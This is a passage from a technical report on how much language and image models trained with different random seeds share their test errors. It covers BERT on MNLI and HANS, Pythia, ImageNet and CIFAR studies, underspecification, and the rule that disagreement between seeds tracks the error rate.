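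Across seeds, the standard deviation of overall accuracy on MNLI was only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points at every model size. But two models of the same size with different pretraining seeds had different results on 10.1% to 10.7% of the examples. Accuracy barely changes because for nearly every example that a retrained model newly gets wrong, it newly gets another right. A retrained model with the same score therefore doesn't necessarily make the same errors.

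(Zhong and colleagues describe those percentages as differing predictions. They equal twice the variances that the paper reports for right-or-wrong results, so they probably count the examples on which one model is right and the other wrong. Examples on which both models choose different wrong answers would then come on top.)

Those variances are what makes the exact calculation possible. Zhong and colleagues split the average error on each example into three parts. Written with the item failure probability $\theta(x)$, the split is

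$$\theta(x) = \theta(x)^2 + V_{\text{pre}}(x) + V_{\text{fine}}(x)$$

Each pretrained model has a failure rate on the example, averaged over fine-tuning seeds, and $V_{\text{pre}}$ is the variance of that rate across pretraining seeds. $V_{\text{fine}}$ is the variance across fine-tuning seeds for a fixed pretrained model, averaged over pretrained models. The paper calls $\theta(x)^2$ the squared bias and uses it to measure how wrong the average prediction is. It is also the probability that two models with independent seeds both miss the example, so its average over the test is $q_{12}$, regardless of how many answers the task has. For two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy, $q_{12}$ is instead the average of $\theta^2 + V_{\text{pre}}$.

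The paper reports the averages of all three parts, which add up to the error rate. The correlations in the last two columns were calculated for this report.

| Size | Error rate | Both miss, different pretraining seeds | Phi, same pretraining seed | Phi, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINI | 25.6% | 20.3% | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| SMALL | 23.2% | 17.9% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| MEDIUM | 21.1% | 15.7% | 0.76 | 0.68 |
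| BASE | 18.7% | 13.4% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| LARGE | 16.1% | 11.1% | 0.68 | 0.63 |

BASE has the same layout as the 25 copies of BERT, and its phi of 0.65 is just above the minimum of 0.62 calculated for them on MNLI. This suggests that their true phi is also near the minimum, meaning that when two copies both get an example wrong, they usually choose the same wrong answer. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the original BERT-Base and got 90.8% accuracy on QQP. If the 25 copies are about that accurate, their 94.1% agreement on QQP also converts to a phi of about 0.65.

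The error correlation between seeds falls as the models grow. Changing the seed changes the results on about 10% of the examples at every size, but the larger models make fewer errors, so a larger share of their errors depends on the seed. Five sizes of BERT on one task are too few to tell whether the correlation keeps falling in much larger models.

Most of the seed variance comes from fine-tuning. On MNLI, the fine-tuning variance is about twice the pretraining variance for MINI and six times for LARGE. Across tasks and scoring methods, the reported ratio is between two and eight. Yang and Park found the opposite, perhaps because their small networks had to generalise to a new kind of question, while the MNLI examples resemble the fine-tuning data. Even on MNLI, varying only the fine-tuning seed would raise the baseline for BASE from 0.65 to 0.72.

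The same data show that a change of recipe may add little disagreement beyond seed noise. Zhong and colleagues found that a LARGE model was right where a BASE model was wrong on 7% of the examples, and wrong where BASE was right on 4.5%, so their results differ on 11.5%. Two BASE models trained with different seeds differ on 10.6% and two LARGE models on 10.1%, which averages about 10.4%. Doubling the number of layers and widening the network therefore added only about one percentage point of disagreement. The phi correlation between BASE and LARGE is about 0.60, compared with a ceiling of 0.64 set by seed variation.

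Some of the 4.5% may come from seed noise rather than from LARGE losing an ability that BASE had. To measure the real loss, Zhong and colleagues averaged each example's results over seeds and built a comparison that contains only noise. They put half of the smaller models and half of the larger ones into one group and the rest into another, so any difference between the groups had to come from the seeds. After allowing for this noise, they found that LARGE was worse than BASE on at least 1.2% of the examples. LARGE was worse than MINI on at least 4%, even though it was about 10 points more accurate overall. Some of these examples had wrong or debatable labels, but most of those they checked by hand did not.

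### Models that answer without fine-tuning

People now mostly use language models that, unlike BERT, generate text and can answer questions without task-specific fine-tuning. Van der Wal and colleagues tested models of this kind, called Pythia, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They compared each model's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of seed 0 at the same size. On two sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and SciQ, Cohen's kappa between seeds rose to about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there for the rest of training.

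This 0.5 is not comparable with the 0.65 for BERT, because this kappa compares answers rather than errors. Its correction for chance accounts for how often each model picks each option, but not for how often it is right. Suppose two models fail independently on four-option questions, pick each option equally often overall and spread their wrong answers evenly. If both are right half the time, their kappa on answers is 0.11. If both are right 80% of the time, it rises to 0.54, although their errors are still independent.

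A kappa of 0.5 therefore indicates considerable shared behaviour in weak models and none in strong ones. Even when the accuracy is known, it doesn't determine the error correlation. Two models that are each right half the time and have a kappa of 0.5 give the same answer on 62.5% of the questions, but their phi could be anything from 0.25 to 1, depending on how often they choose the same wrong option.

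The early peak, an example of this problem, came after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when the models still knew very little. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models from all the seeds were at first choosing the same incorrect default answer. They also compared each model with its final version. That kappa was also near 0.5 between about steps 1,000 and 10,000, so by step 10,000 a model agreed with its own final answers about as well as with those of a model trained from another seed at the same step.

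On several harder tests, including ARC-Challenge and the pronoun puzzles of WinoGrande, all the models did no better than random guessing. A model's right and wrong answers on these tests are little evidence of which questions are hard for it, and a seed baseline from such a test would be useless for judging capable models.

Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. A developer would probably notice these problems and not release such a model, so a baseline for released models should leave these runs out.

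### How seeds diverge during training

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the same Pythia runs to follow the difference between seeds step by step. They did not compare answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and they compared these probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

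$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_{t} p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p'(t)}$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities that two seeds assign to the token $t$ after the same text. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions. They averaged it over 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on, for five of the ten seeds.

The seeds went through four phases:

- Until about step 16, every model gave almost the same probability to every token, so all of them were alike.
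- Up to step 256 they became much more alike, because they all learned how common each word is.
- From there to about step 2,000 they moved apart quickly as they began to use the context.
- After that they slowly became more alike again.

The models kept getting better at prediction throughout, including in the third phase. The predictions of two runs can therefore diverge even as both move closer to the true distribution of text.

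The larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest finished training about as far apart as they had started. The 410-million-parameter result may understate this trend, because four of the ten pairs formed by its five seeds involve seed 3, one of the two damaged runs. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measured the divergence between the finished 410-million-parameter models and found that seeds 3 and 4 were much further from the others than the others were from each other.

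This doesn't necessarily contradict the BERT results, where the error correlation fell with size. Only the BERT models were fine-tuned, and Zhong and colleagues found that the variance from fine-tuning grew with size while the variance from pretraining shrank, from 0.017 in MINI to 0.007 in LARGE. The measures also differ. Divergence covers all predictions, so it can fall in larger models even if the few errors they still make depend more on chance.

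Models trained with different seeds stayed close on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", and differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens they ended training further apart than they had begun. Seeds may well disagree more on test questions about rare names and facts than the average divergence suggests, though Fehlauer and colleagues did not test this. They repeated the analysis on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, and found broadly the same phases. The 25 BERT copies also moved apart and then slowly back together, though their saved states begin too late in training to show the early phases.

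### Larger and newer models

The largest models in these studies are the ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. Each used the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and trained on 210 billion tokens. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. For each test, the paper reports the standard deviation of the score across seeds, averaged over 21 points in training, and the margin of error due to the limited number of questions.

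The standard deviation of scores across seeds was usually small. It was 0.21 percentage points on HellaSwag (about 10,000 questions that ask for a plausible ending), 0.80 on ARC-Challenge (1,165 questions) and 2.15 on COPA (only 100 questions). The BERT results show that errors can change across seeds even when the score is stable. Under one assumption, though, these standard deviations still provide some information about shared errors.

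Assume that a new seed changes the results on different questions independently of each other. On a test with $N$ questions, the variance of the score across seeds is then $E[\theta(1-\theta)]/N$. The ordinary sampling variance of a score with error rate $q$ is $q(1-q)/N$. Because the seed baseline equals $1 - E[\theta(1-\theta)]/(q(1-q))$,

$$\phi \approx 1 - \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation across seeds}}{\text{standard error from sampling questions}}\right)^2$$

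If models trained with different seeds missed entirely unrelated sets of questions, their scores would vary as much as if each model had taken a different random test. The more questions the models all get right or all get wrong, whatever the seed, the less their scores can vary.

On ARC-Challenge, the 95% margin of error is 2.74 points, which corresponds to a standard error of 1.40, and the estimated phi is 0.67. Across the six multiple-choice tests on which the models clearly beat random guessing, the estimates range from that value to 0.84 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. They are somewhat higher than for BERT, as one might expect when only the initial weights change and there is no fine-tuning.

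These estimates are much weaker evidence than the BERT figures because they rely on the assumption of independence. That assumption fails on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where scores vary slightly more across seeds than the sampling error. The formula gives a phi of −0.13 there, but a seed baseline can't be negative. Some runs must have been better than others at many TriviaQA questions at once, which increases the variance of the score and makes the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high if one run favours a particular kind of answer, because it then gains on some questions and loses on others, and its score hardly changes. With right-or-wrong records for each question, phi could be calculated without assuming independence.

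The question format also affected how much scores varied between seeds. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, the models scored 26%, near chance, when they had to answer with a letter, and the standard deviation across seeds was 0.57 points. When Madaan and colleagues instead let them choose between the full answer texts, accuracy rose to 37% and the standard deviation fell to 0.22 points.

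Two papers from 2026 compared models that differ only in seed with other kinds of model pairs, but used measures other than test errors. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly two models distribute their attention over the tokens of a document. Average agreement was 0.82 for 225 pairs of Pythia models that differed only in pretraining seed, and 0.76 for pairs with different developers, data and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). The seed pairs were scored on longer documents, so the two averages aren't directly comparable, and similar attention doesn't guarantee similar answers. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of safety failures, reports correlations of 0.79 to 0.83 between 1-billion-parameter models from three pretraining runs of one recipe. Repeating a run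 from its own seed gave only slightly higher correlations.

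## Do seeds agree less on unfamiliar test data?

The retraining studies above mostly tested models on questions similar to their training data. On unfamiliar questions, models that differ only in seed usually agree less, even when their ordinary test scores are nearly identical. The exceptions are questions that almost all the models get right or almost all get wrong. A seed baseline measured on one test can therefore be very inaccurate for another.

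### Underspecification and structural failure

Suppose that most of the birds in a set of training photographs are in the countryside and most of the cars are in cities. A network that recognises backgrounds and one that recognises objects will both label nearly all of these photographs correctly. Only an unusual photograph, such as one of a bird in a city street, shows which kind of network a training run has produced. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) uses this example to explain *underspecification*, where many models are equally accurate on training and ordinary test data but behave differently on other data.

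The main experimental work on the problem is an older paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). In its setup, the training data and the ordinary test data both come from a distribution $P$. $R_P(f)$ is the average loss of a model $f$ on $P$, and $\mathcal{F}^*$ is the set of models a recipe could return whose $R_P$ is close to the lowest possible. The recipe is underspecified if $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains many different models. This does no harm on data from $P$. But if the models in $\mathcal{F}^*$ behave differently on some other distribution $P'$, the developer can't tell them apart through training or ordinary testing, and gets one of them by chance.

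Their simplest example is an epidemic with two unknowns, the rate $\beta$ at which infected people infect others and the average number of days $D$ they stay infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so the number of infected people grows at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, and the case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.3 per day with either $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$ or $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$. Both pairs fit the early data, but at the peak about 23% of the population is infected with $D = 5$ and about 40% with $D = 10$. (These values are this report's own. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude.) In their fits, the values the program returned depended on its starting value for $D$.

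Models can also fail on new data because a clue that was useful in training no longer works. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. If the doctors knew things that the photographs didn't show, the most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink, and it will do badly on patients without any. They call this a *structural* failure. Every seed should produce it, because using the ink lowers the loss in every run. In an underspecified task, a model that ignored the misleading clue would score just as well on ordinary data, so seeds may differ in whether they rely on it.

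The two kinds of failure have opposite effects on a seed baseline. A structural failure pushes an item's failure probability towards 1, so all the seeds make the same error. Underspecification leaves the probability in the middle, so two seeds often get different results.

### Retraining and stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by retraining a model many times, usually changing only the seed, and confirming that the copies had almost the same ordinary test accuracy. They then compared the copies on *stress tests*, which probe a particular weakness, for example by scoring subgroups separately, using data from a different source, or altering one detail of an input to see whether the answer changes. For each test, they asked how much the copies varied, whether ordinary accuracy predicted which copies would do well, and whether the differences were more than sampling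 noise.

The image experiments used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, trained from scratch. They also used 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, fine-tuned from a single pretrained model with varying seeds and methods of setting the initial weights for fine-tuning. The ordinary test was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The stress tests were damaged versions of the same photographs and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

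| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies vary about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary photographs. The effect of the seed is still much smaller than the effect of the pixelation. The average copy loses 56 points, while the standard deviation between copies is 2.4 points.

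On ordinary ImageNet, the copies' scores varied about as much as they would if errors fell at random among the copies. On ObjectNet they varied more than that, so some copies really were better at it. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found the same contrast with far more runs. Across 60,000 networks trained on the small CIFAR-10 images, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and independent errors on different images would have produced 0.145. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. But when the test data came from a different distribution, Jordan found that errors were no longer close to independent. The phi estimates for the 7-billion-parameter models assumed independent errors, so the same method shouldn't be used on a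 stress test.

The medical evidence is more limited because it comes from fewer models. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' scores varied more on a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The new camera supplied only 287 photographs, against 3,712 in the ordinary set, but the difference remained after allowing for the extra noise in a smaller sample (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied noticeably in accuracy on two skin types, though sampling noise could easily explain the variation on one (p = 0.29) and less easily on the other (p = 0.03).

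A third medical model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records, and its test comes closest to comparing errors. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. These changes should have had little effect on a model that relied on the patient's physiology. Two copies that differed only in seed both changed many decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

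For language, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the 340-million-parameter model BERT Large with five seeds and fine-tuned each result with 20 more. On one task, deciding which noun a pronoun refers to, all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences whose wording already settled the answer, and measured how closely a model's choices still followed the actual share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of pronoun-resolving system, so changing the seed had about as much effect as changing the type of system.

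The five pretrained models also differed on StereoSet, a test of whether a language model prefers stereotyped completions of a sentence. Their overall scores spanned 3.35 points. The top six models on the public leaderboard spanned a smaller range, even though they differed in size, architecture and training data. Someone comparing two of those leaderboard models could have mistaken a seed effect for an effect of these differences.

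Across the 100 BERT models, ordinary accuracy barely predicted performance on unfamiliar data. Its rank correlation was 0.08 with scores on the pronoun stress test and 0.07 with scores on HANS, a test of sentence understanding. A model's HANS score was also almost unrelated to its scores on the other language stress tests.

### One hundred runs on misleading sentences

The most detailed figures on HANS come from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final layer. In MNLI, a sentence that reuses the words of another usually follows from it, so a model can score well by checking for shared words. HANS contains some sentences where this shortcut works and others where it gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited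 the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences use the same words.

All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and pairs of runs gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of the examples. On the sentences with a swapped subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The best and worst runs must therefore have given different answers on at least 66% of those sentences.

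Accuracy did not vary like this across the whole of HANS. The runs were fairly consistent on five of its six main categories, and the large differences came from sentences that reuse the same words in a different order:

| Sentence type where the shortcut fails | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
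| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Every run failed almost completely on the passive sentences, so any two runs gave different answers on at most about 2% of them. These sentences are as unfamiliar as the others, but the seed makes hardly any difference because unfamiliarity lowers agreement only where runs learn different rules.

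*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups of runs, one that uses sentence structure with some success and one that treats a sentence roughly as a bag of words. It also cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues (2022) that the groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, meaning that a path from one group's weights to the other's passes through weights that perform worse. If so, each seed leads to one of two distinct solutions, and the accuracies aren't merely scattered around an average.

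McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation. Sellam and colleagues tested this with 25 copies of BERT, each pretrained with a different seed. On the HANS sentences where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, two models fine-tuned from the same copy agreed on 88.3%, while two models from different copies agreed on 81.9%. That drop of 6.4 points compares with 3.5 points on MNLI. Average accuracy on these HANS sentences differed by nearly 20 points between pretraining seeds.

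Sellam and colleagues found another pretraining effect on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which a pronoun may refer to a person with one of 60 occupations. Accuracy varied little across the seeds (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the correlation between the models' gender bias for an occupation and that occupation's actual gender balance ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. This correlation measures bias rather than shared error. The researchers then trained 25 pronoun classifiers on each of five pretrained copies. Average bias was 0.368 for seed 0 and 0.571 for seed 1 (p = 0.009 for the difference).

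They ran that test after seed 1 had already stood out from the other four, so the p-value probably somewhat overstates the strength of the result. A comparison over all 25 seeds doesn't have this problem. The seeds' average bias scores had a spread of 0.11, compared with about 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed made no difference.

These results are from 2019 to 2021, on models trained for one narrow task. More recent work shows the same pattern only in some cases. Yang and Park's small networks did vary widely on questions that mixed regions. But in the 2026 study of jailbreaks, which are also unlike ordinary test questions, different pretraining runs stayed strongly correlated. Modern chatbots train on so much text that it is often hard to tell which questions are unfamiliar to them.

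### A separate baseline for each test

The table shows how much lower the error correlation (phi) between seeds is on HANS. HANS has two possible answers when "contradiction" and "neutral" are counted as one, as is usual for this test, so the agreement figures convert exactly to phi if the average accuracy is known. Accuracy depends strongly on the seed, so the table gives phi for several average accuracies. The average accuracy over the 100 runs of McCoy and colleagues was about 15%.

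| Average accuracy | Phi, same pretraining seed | Phi, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 25% | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 35% | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The last row is the maximum because $2q(1-q)$ is at most one half. On MNLI, phi for the same copies with different pretraining seeds was probably near 0.65, so the HANS baseline is lower unless the copies got about half of these sentences right. At 15% accuracy, it is less than half the MNLI baseline.

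Comparisons between developers therefore need a seed baseline from the same test. Suppose models from two developers have an error correlation of 0.25 on both MNLI and HANS, and that both recipes have the same seed baseline on each test. On MNLI that baseline is about 0.65, so 0.25 is only 38% of it, and the two recipes tend to fail on quite different questions. If the HANS baseline is 0.29, the same 0.25 is 86% of it, and nearly the same sentences are hard for both recipes. Applying the MNLI baseline to HANS would make the recipes look far more different than they are.

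The baseline disagreement between seeds also rises on unfamiliar data. Two seeds of BERT disagree on 9.9% of MNLI examples and on 18.1% of the misleading HANS sentences. If two developers' models disagreed on 20% of the examples in each dataset, differences between their training recipes would account for about 10 percentage points on MNLI but only 2 on HANS.

More disagreement doesn't always mean a lower error correlation. For the 113 object classes shared by ImageNet and ObjectNet, two ResNet-50 copies disagree on 24.5% of the ImageNet photographs and 50.9% of the ObjectNet ones. But the copies also make far more errors on ObjectNet, which gives them more opportunities to disagree. Relative to ResNet-50's error rate, disagreement barely changes, from 0.66 on all of ImageNet to 0.69 on ObjectNet. For BiT, it rises from 0.46 to 0.53.

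With so many possible labels, these figures can't be converted into a single phi. For BiT, phi must be at least 0.73 on ImageNet and at least 0.49 on ObjectNet, and it could be close to 1 on both. Seeds clearly disagree more on ObjectNet, but their errors may be no less correlated.

Stress tests also make any single pair of models less informative. If one run learns the shortcut and another doesn't, they will differ on whole families of sentences, while two runs that both learn it may answer almost identically. A baseline estimated from two seeds might therefore take nearly any value, even if the test has thousands of questions.

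### Errors that every seed makes

On ordinary questions, some errors persist when the seed changes. In the MNLI results of McCoy and colleagues, all 100 runs got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong. If every example had been equally hard, with a 16% chance of an error in each run, the expected number missed by all 100 would have been practically zero. A typical run misses about 1,570 examples, so about a third of its errors are shared by every other run.

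Some of these are probably mistakes in the answer key. In one, the first sentence gives a percentage of empty hospital beds, and the second attributes the same figure to "the report". The answer key marks the second as following from the first, although the first mentions no report. Other examples need knowledge or reasoning that all the runs seem to lack. One requires knowing that a forearm is longer than a couple of inches, and another requires counting the kinds of "load time" and finding two rather than three. A different shuffle of the training examples is unlikely to fix either of these.

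Stable errors occur on HANS as well, even though the same runs differed so much on swapped subjects and objects. No run got more than 4% of the passive sentences right. Almost every run concluded from "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" that the athletes saw the author, and the most accurate run got only 3% of such sentences right.

Phi is a poor tool for finding errors like these. If two runs each miss 99% of the passive sentences, they would miss about 98% in common even if their failures were independent, so phi can be close to zero although the runs share nearly all their errors. The item failure probabilities are more useful for judging whether a second seed would catch the first one's mistakes. They are near 1 for the passive sentences and spread over the middle of the range for many of the others.

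All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT, so their unanimity shows only that the errors persist when the fine-tuning seed changes. Some of the 526 errors would probably disappear in a copy pretrained from scratch with a different seed, since Sellam and colleagues found that changing the pretraining seed lowers agreement even on MNLI.

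## Why do models that differ only in seed share so many errors?

Models that differ only in seed share errors because some items have a much higher failure probability than others. Nearly every run may miss an item because the answer key is wrong or because the item has several defensible answers. In either case, a model can be marked wrong for a good answer, and every similar model will be too. The training data may also contain nothing that prepares a model for the item. Or the architecture and optimiser may favour a particular kind of solution, so that every run learns the same misleading rule from data that would have supported a better one. In their 2023 paper on image features, Jiang and colleagues call the last two causes finite sample error and inductive bias mismatch, respectively.

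All three causes can push an item's failure probability towards 1, so a retraining study can't show which one is responsible. They need different remedies, such as correcting a wrong answer key or providing better data for a network that never learned to recognise the object.

### Images that every network gets right or wrong

In *Trivial or Impossible* (2021), Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-18, on ImageNet and compared it with variants, most of which differed from it in only one respect. Five variants had a new seed for the initial weights and five had a new data order. Others had a different optimiser, batch size, learning rate or architecture, or trained for one or ten extra epochs (passes through the data). Another five kept the same seeds and differed only in allowing small irregularities in graphics card calculations.

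The error consistency between two networks was about 0.7 regardless of what was changed. With an average error rate of about 31%, this means that each network makes about 79% of the other's errors. Changing the architecture made hardly more difference than irregularities in the graphics card's computations.

All 13 kinds of network classified the same 48.2% of the 50,000 test images correctly, and all 13 misclassified another 14.3%. If the images had been equally hard and the networks' errors independent, all 13 would have been right on about 0.8% of the images and all wrong on almost none. The images that all 13 missed make up nearly half of an average network's errors.

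Meding and colleagues then repeated the count with 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network and OpenAI's CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. They classed 46.0% of the images as "trivial", meaning that all the models get them right, and 11.5% as "impossible", meaning that none does. (For these 11 models, one passage of the paper allows a single exception in each group.)

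Wrong labels are an obvious possible cause, since earlier work had found them on about 6% of these test images. Meding and colleagues marked the images with suspected label errors in their counts and concluded that these errors amplify the pattern but don't cause it. Figures in their appendix allow a rough check. An automated search had flagged 5,440 images as possible label errors, and 2,643 of those were neither trivial nor impossible. Even if the other 2,797 were all impossible, they would make up just under half of the roughly 5,750 impossible images, although the search may have missed some label errors.

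The true share may not be far below that limit. For an experiment with human observers, the researchers drew 100 images at random from each of the three groups and removed those with known label errors. This left only 57 images in at least one group, presumably the impossible one. If so, about four in ten of the impossible images in that sample had wrong labels. That seems more than a minor influence, although most of the sample had no known label errors.

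The observers' answers suggest why the rest are difficult. The networks averaged 64% accuracy on images with a clear main category and 37% on images without one. Their accuracy was 61% on images that showed objects normally and 34% on images that showed them very oddly. When an image contains several objects but has only one accepted label, the difficulty is close to a labelling problem, even if the label is correct. Errors on odd viewpoints are more likely to come from a gap in the training data. In a separate test, observers who saw a trivial and an impossible image side by side picked the harder one 81% of the time, so people can see much of what makes these images hard.

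Ambiguous labels don't seem to explain why networks split on the remaining images. Images that the automated search flagged and human raters disagreed about made up 9% of the in-between group and 8.8% of the whole test set.

When Meding and colleagues removed both the trivial and the impossible images, error consistency fell sharply, in many cases nearly to zero. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because the seed baseline is proportional to the variance of the item failure probabilities, and items with probabilities near 0 or 1 contribute most of that variance. Some of the drop also comes from choosing the images with the same models that are then compared. With just two equally accurate models, the method would leave only the images on which exactly one is right, and error consistency would be −1. The bias is smaller with 11 or 13 models, but it still lowers error consistency.

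Models can share errors even on artificial images with correct labels. Meding and colleagues also made a dataset of pure random noise with 100 classes, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in class 1, 2 in class 2, and so on. Classes 1 and 2 are easy to tell apart, but classes 99 and 100 are almost the same. Every label is correct by construction, yet the networks' errors were about as consistent as on ImageNet, because the same classes were hard for all of them.

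### When two seeds disagree as often as one errs

If two models each have an error rate of $e$, and there are two possible answers, their disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0 (they make the same errors) to $2e$ (they share none). *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that image classifiers trained with different seeds disagree at a rate of about $e$, near the middle of that range. For 100 copies of ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with different initial weights, the average error rate was 33.7% and the average disagreement rate was 30.7%. When only the data order differed, the averages were 33.5% and 30.2%.

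Their explanation is *calibration*. The share of seeds that choose an answer serves as a level of confidence in it, and the seeds are calibrated if that share matches how often answers with that share are correct. For example, answers that 70% of the seeds choose would be correct 70% of the time.

The proof is short for a test with two answers, yes and no. Take all the items on which a share $s$ of seeds answers yes. Two seeds disagree on such an item with probability $2s(1-s)$. If the seeds are calibrated, yes is correct on a share $s$ of these items, and there a seed errs with probability $1-s$. On the other $1-s$ of the items, no is correct and a seed errs with probability $s$. The error rate is therefore

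$$s(1-s) + (1-s)s = 2s(1-s)$$

which equals the disagreement. The same holds for every value of $s$, and so for the whole test.

This rule fixes the seed baseline on a two-option test. Disagreement is $2(e - q_{12})$, where $q_{12}$ is the share of items that both seeds miss. Setting it equal to $e$ gives $q_{12} = e/2$, so two seeds share exactly half their errors, and

$$\phi = \frac{e/2 - e^2}{e(1-e)} = \frac{0.5 - e}{1 - e}$$

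If two models have the same error rate and share half their errors, the phi correlation between their errors is 0.44 at a 10% error rate, 0.29 at 30%, and always below 0.5. With more than two answer options, they share at least half their errors, because both can be wrong and still choose different answers.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the calibration condition is so strong that the conclusion follows almost immediately. The disagreement between two seeds is the error rate that one seed would have if the other's answers were the answer key. Calibration in this sense already requires the real key to match the seeds' answers at every level of confidence, so average disagreement equals average error.

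Kirsch and Gal also call the method circular. Jiang and colleagues presented disagreement as a way to estimate a model's error rate without labels, but checking the calibration requires labels, and anyone who has them can measure the error rate directly. Calibration on one dataset may not carry over to new data. In an experiment with 25 networks, Kirsch and Gal found that calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and was worse still on images from a different source.

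After reading a draft of the criticism, Jiang and colleagues accepted the point about labels in the final version of their paper. They replied that calibration seems safe to assume on ordinary test data, but acknowledged that they had no theory of when it should hold. They had also shown that disagreement can equal error without calibration, so observing the equality doesn't prove that calibration explains it. The link between disagreement and error is better supported than that explanation. Kirsch and Gal found that error still rose almost linearly with disagreement even where calibration deteriorated, and they thought the calibration measures could not explain this.

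The circularity matters less for a seed baseline, because anyone calculating an error correlation already has the correct answers. They can therefore use calibration as a reference point, and departures from it are informative.

### Language models share more than half their errors

The 25 BERT copies clearly depart from the rule. On MRPC, where pairs of copies disagree on 9.6% of examples and the error rate is 14.0%, they share about 66% of their errors instead of the predicted half, and phi is 0.60 instead of 0.42. On RTE, they also share more errors than the rule predicts.

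This also happens in image classification. In one experiment in the 2023 paper, Jiang and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two, and their networks were right on 80% of the images and agreed on 85%. They treat a 5-point gap as close to the rule that agreement equals accuracy, but the gap is large for error correlation. It raises the share of one network's errors that another also makes from 50% to about 63%, and phi from 0.38 to 0.53.

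The item failure probabilities $\theta$ show where the excess comes from. On a two-option test, the difference between error and disagreement is

$$e - d = E[\theta] - 2E[\theta(1-\theta)] = E[\theta(2\theta - 1)]$$

An item contributes a positive amount only if most seeds miss it. Contributions range from −1/8, for an item that a quarter of the seeds miss, to 1, for an item that every seed misses. The rule holds when these contributions add up to zero. On MRPC they add up to 4.4 percentage points, so at least 4.4% of the items must be ones that most seeds miss.

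Wrong labels could produce this result. Suppose 4.4% of the test items are mislabeled and the models from every seed answer them correctly, so all of them are marked wrong. On the remaining items, suppose the models are calibrated, with error and disagreement rates of about 10%. Over the whole test, disagreement is then 9.6% and the error rate is 14.0%, as observed. Items that are too hard for all the models would have the same effect, so this doesn't show that MRPC has that many wrong labels.

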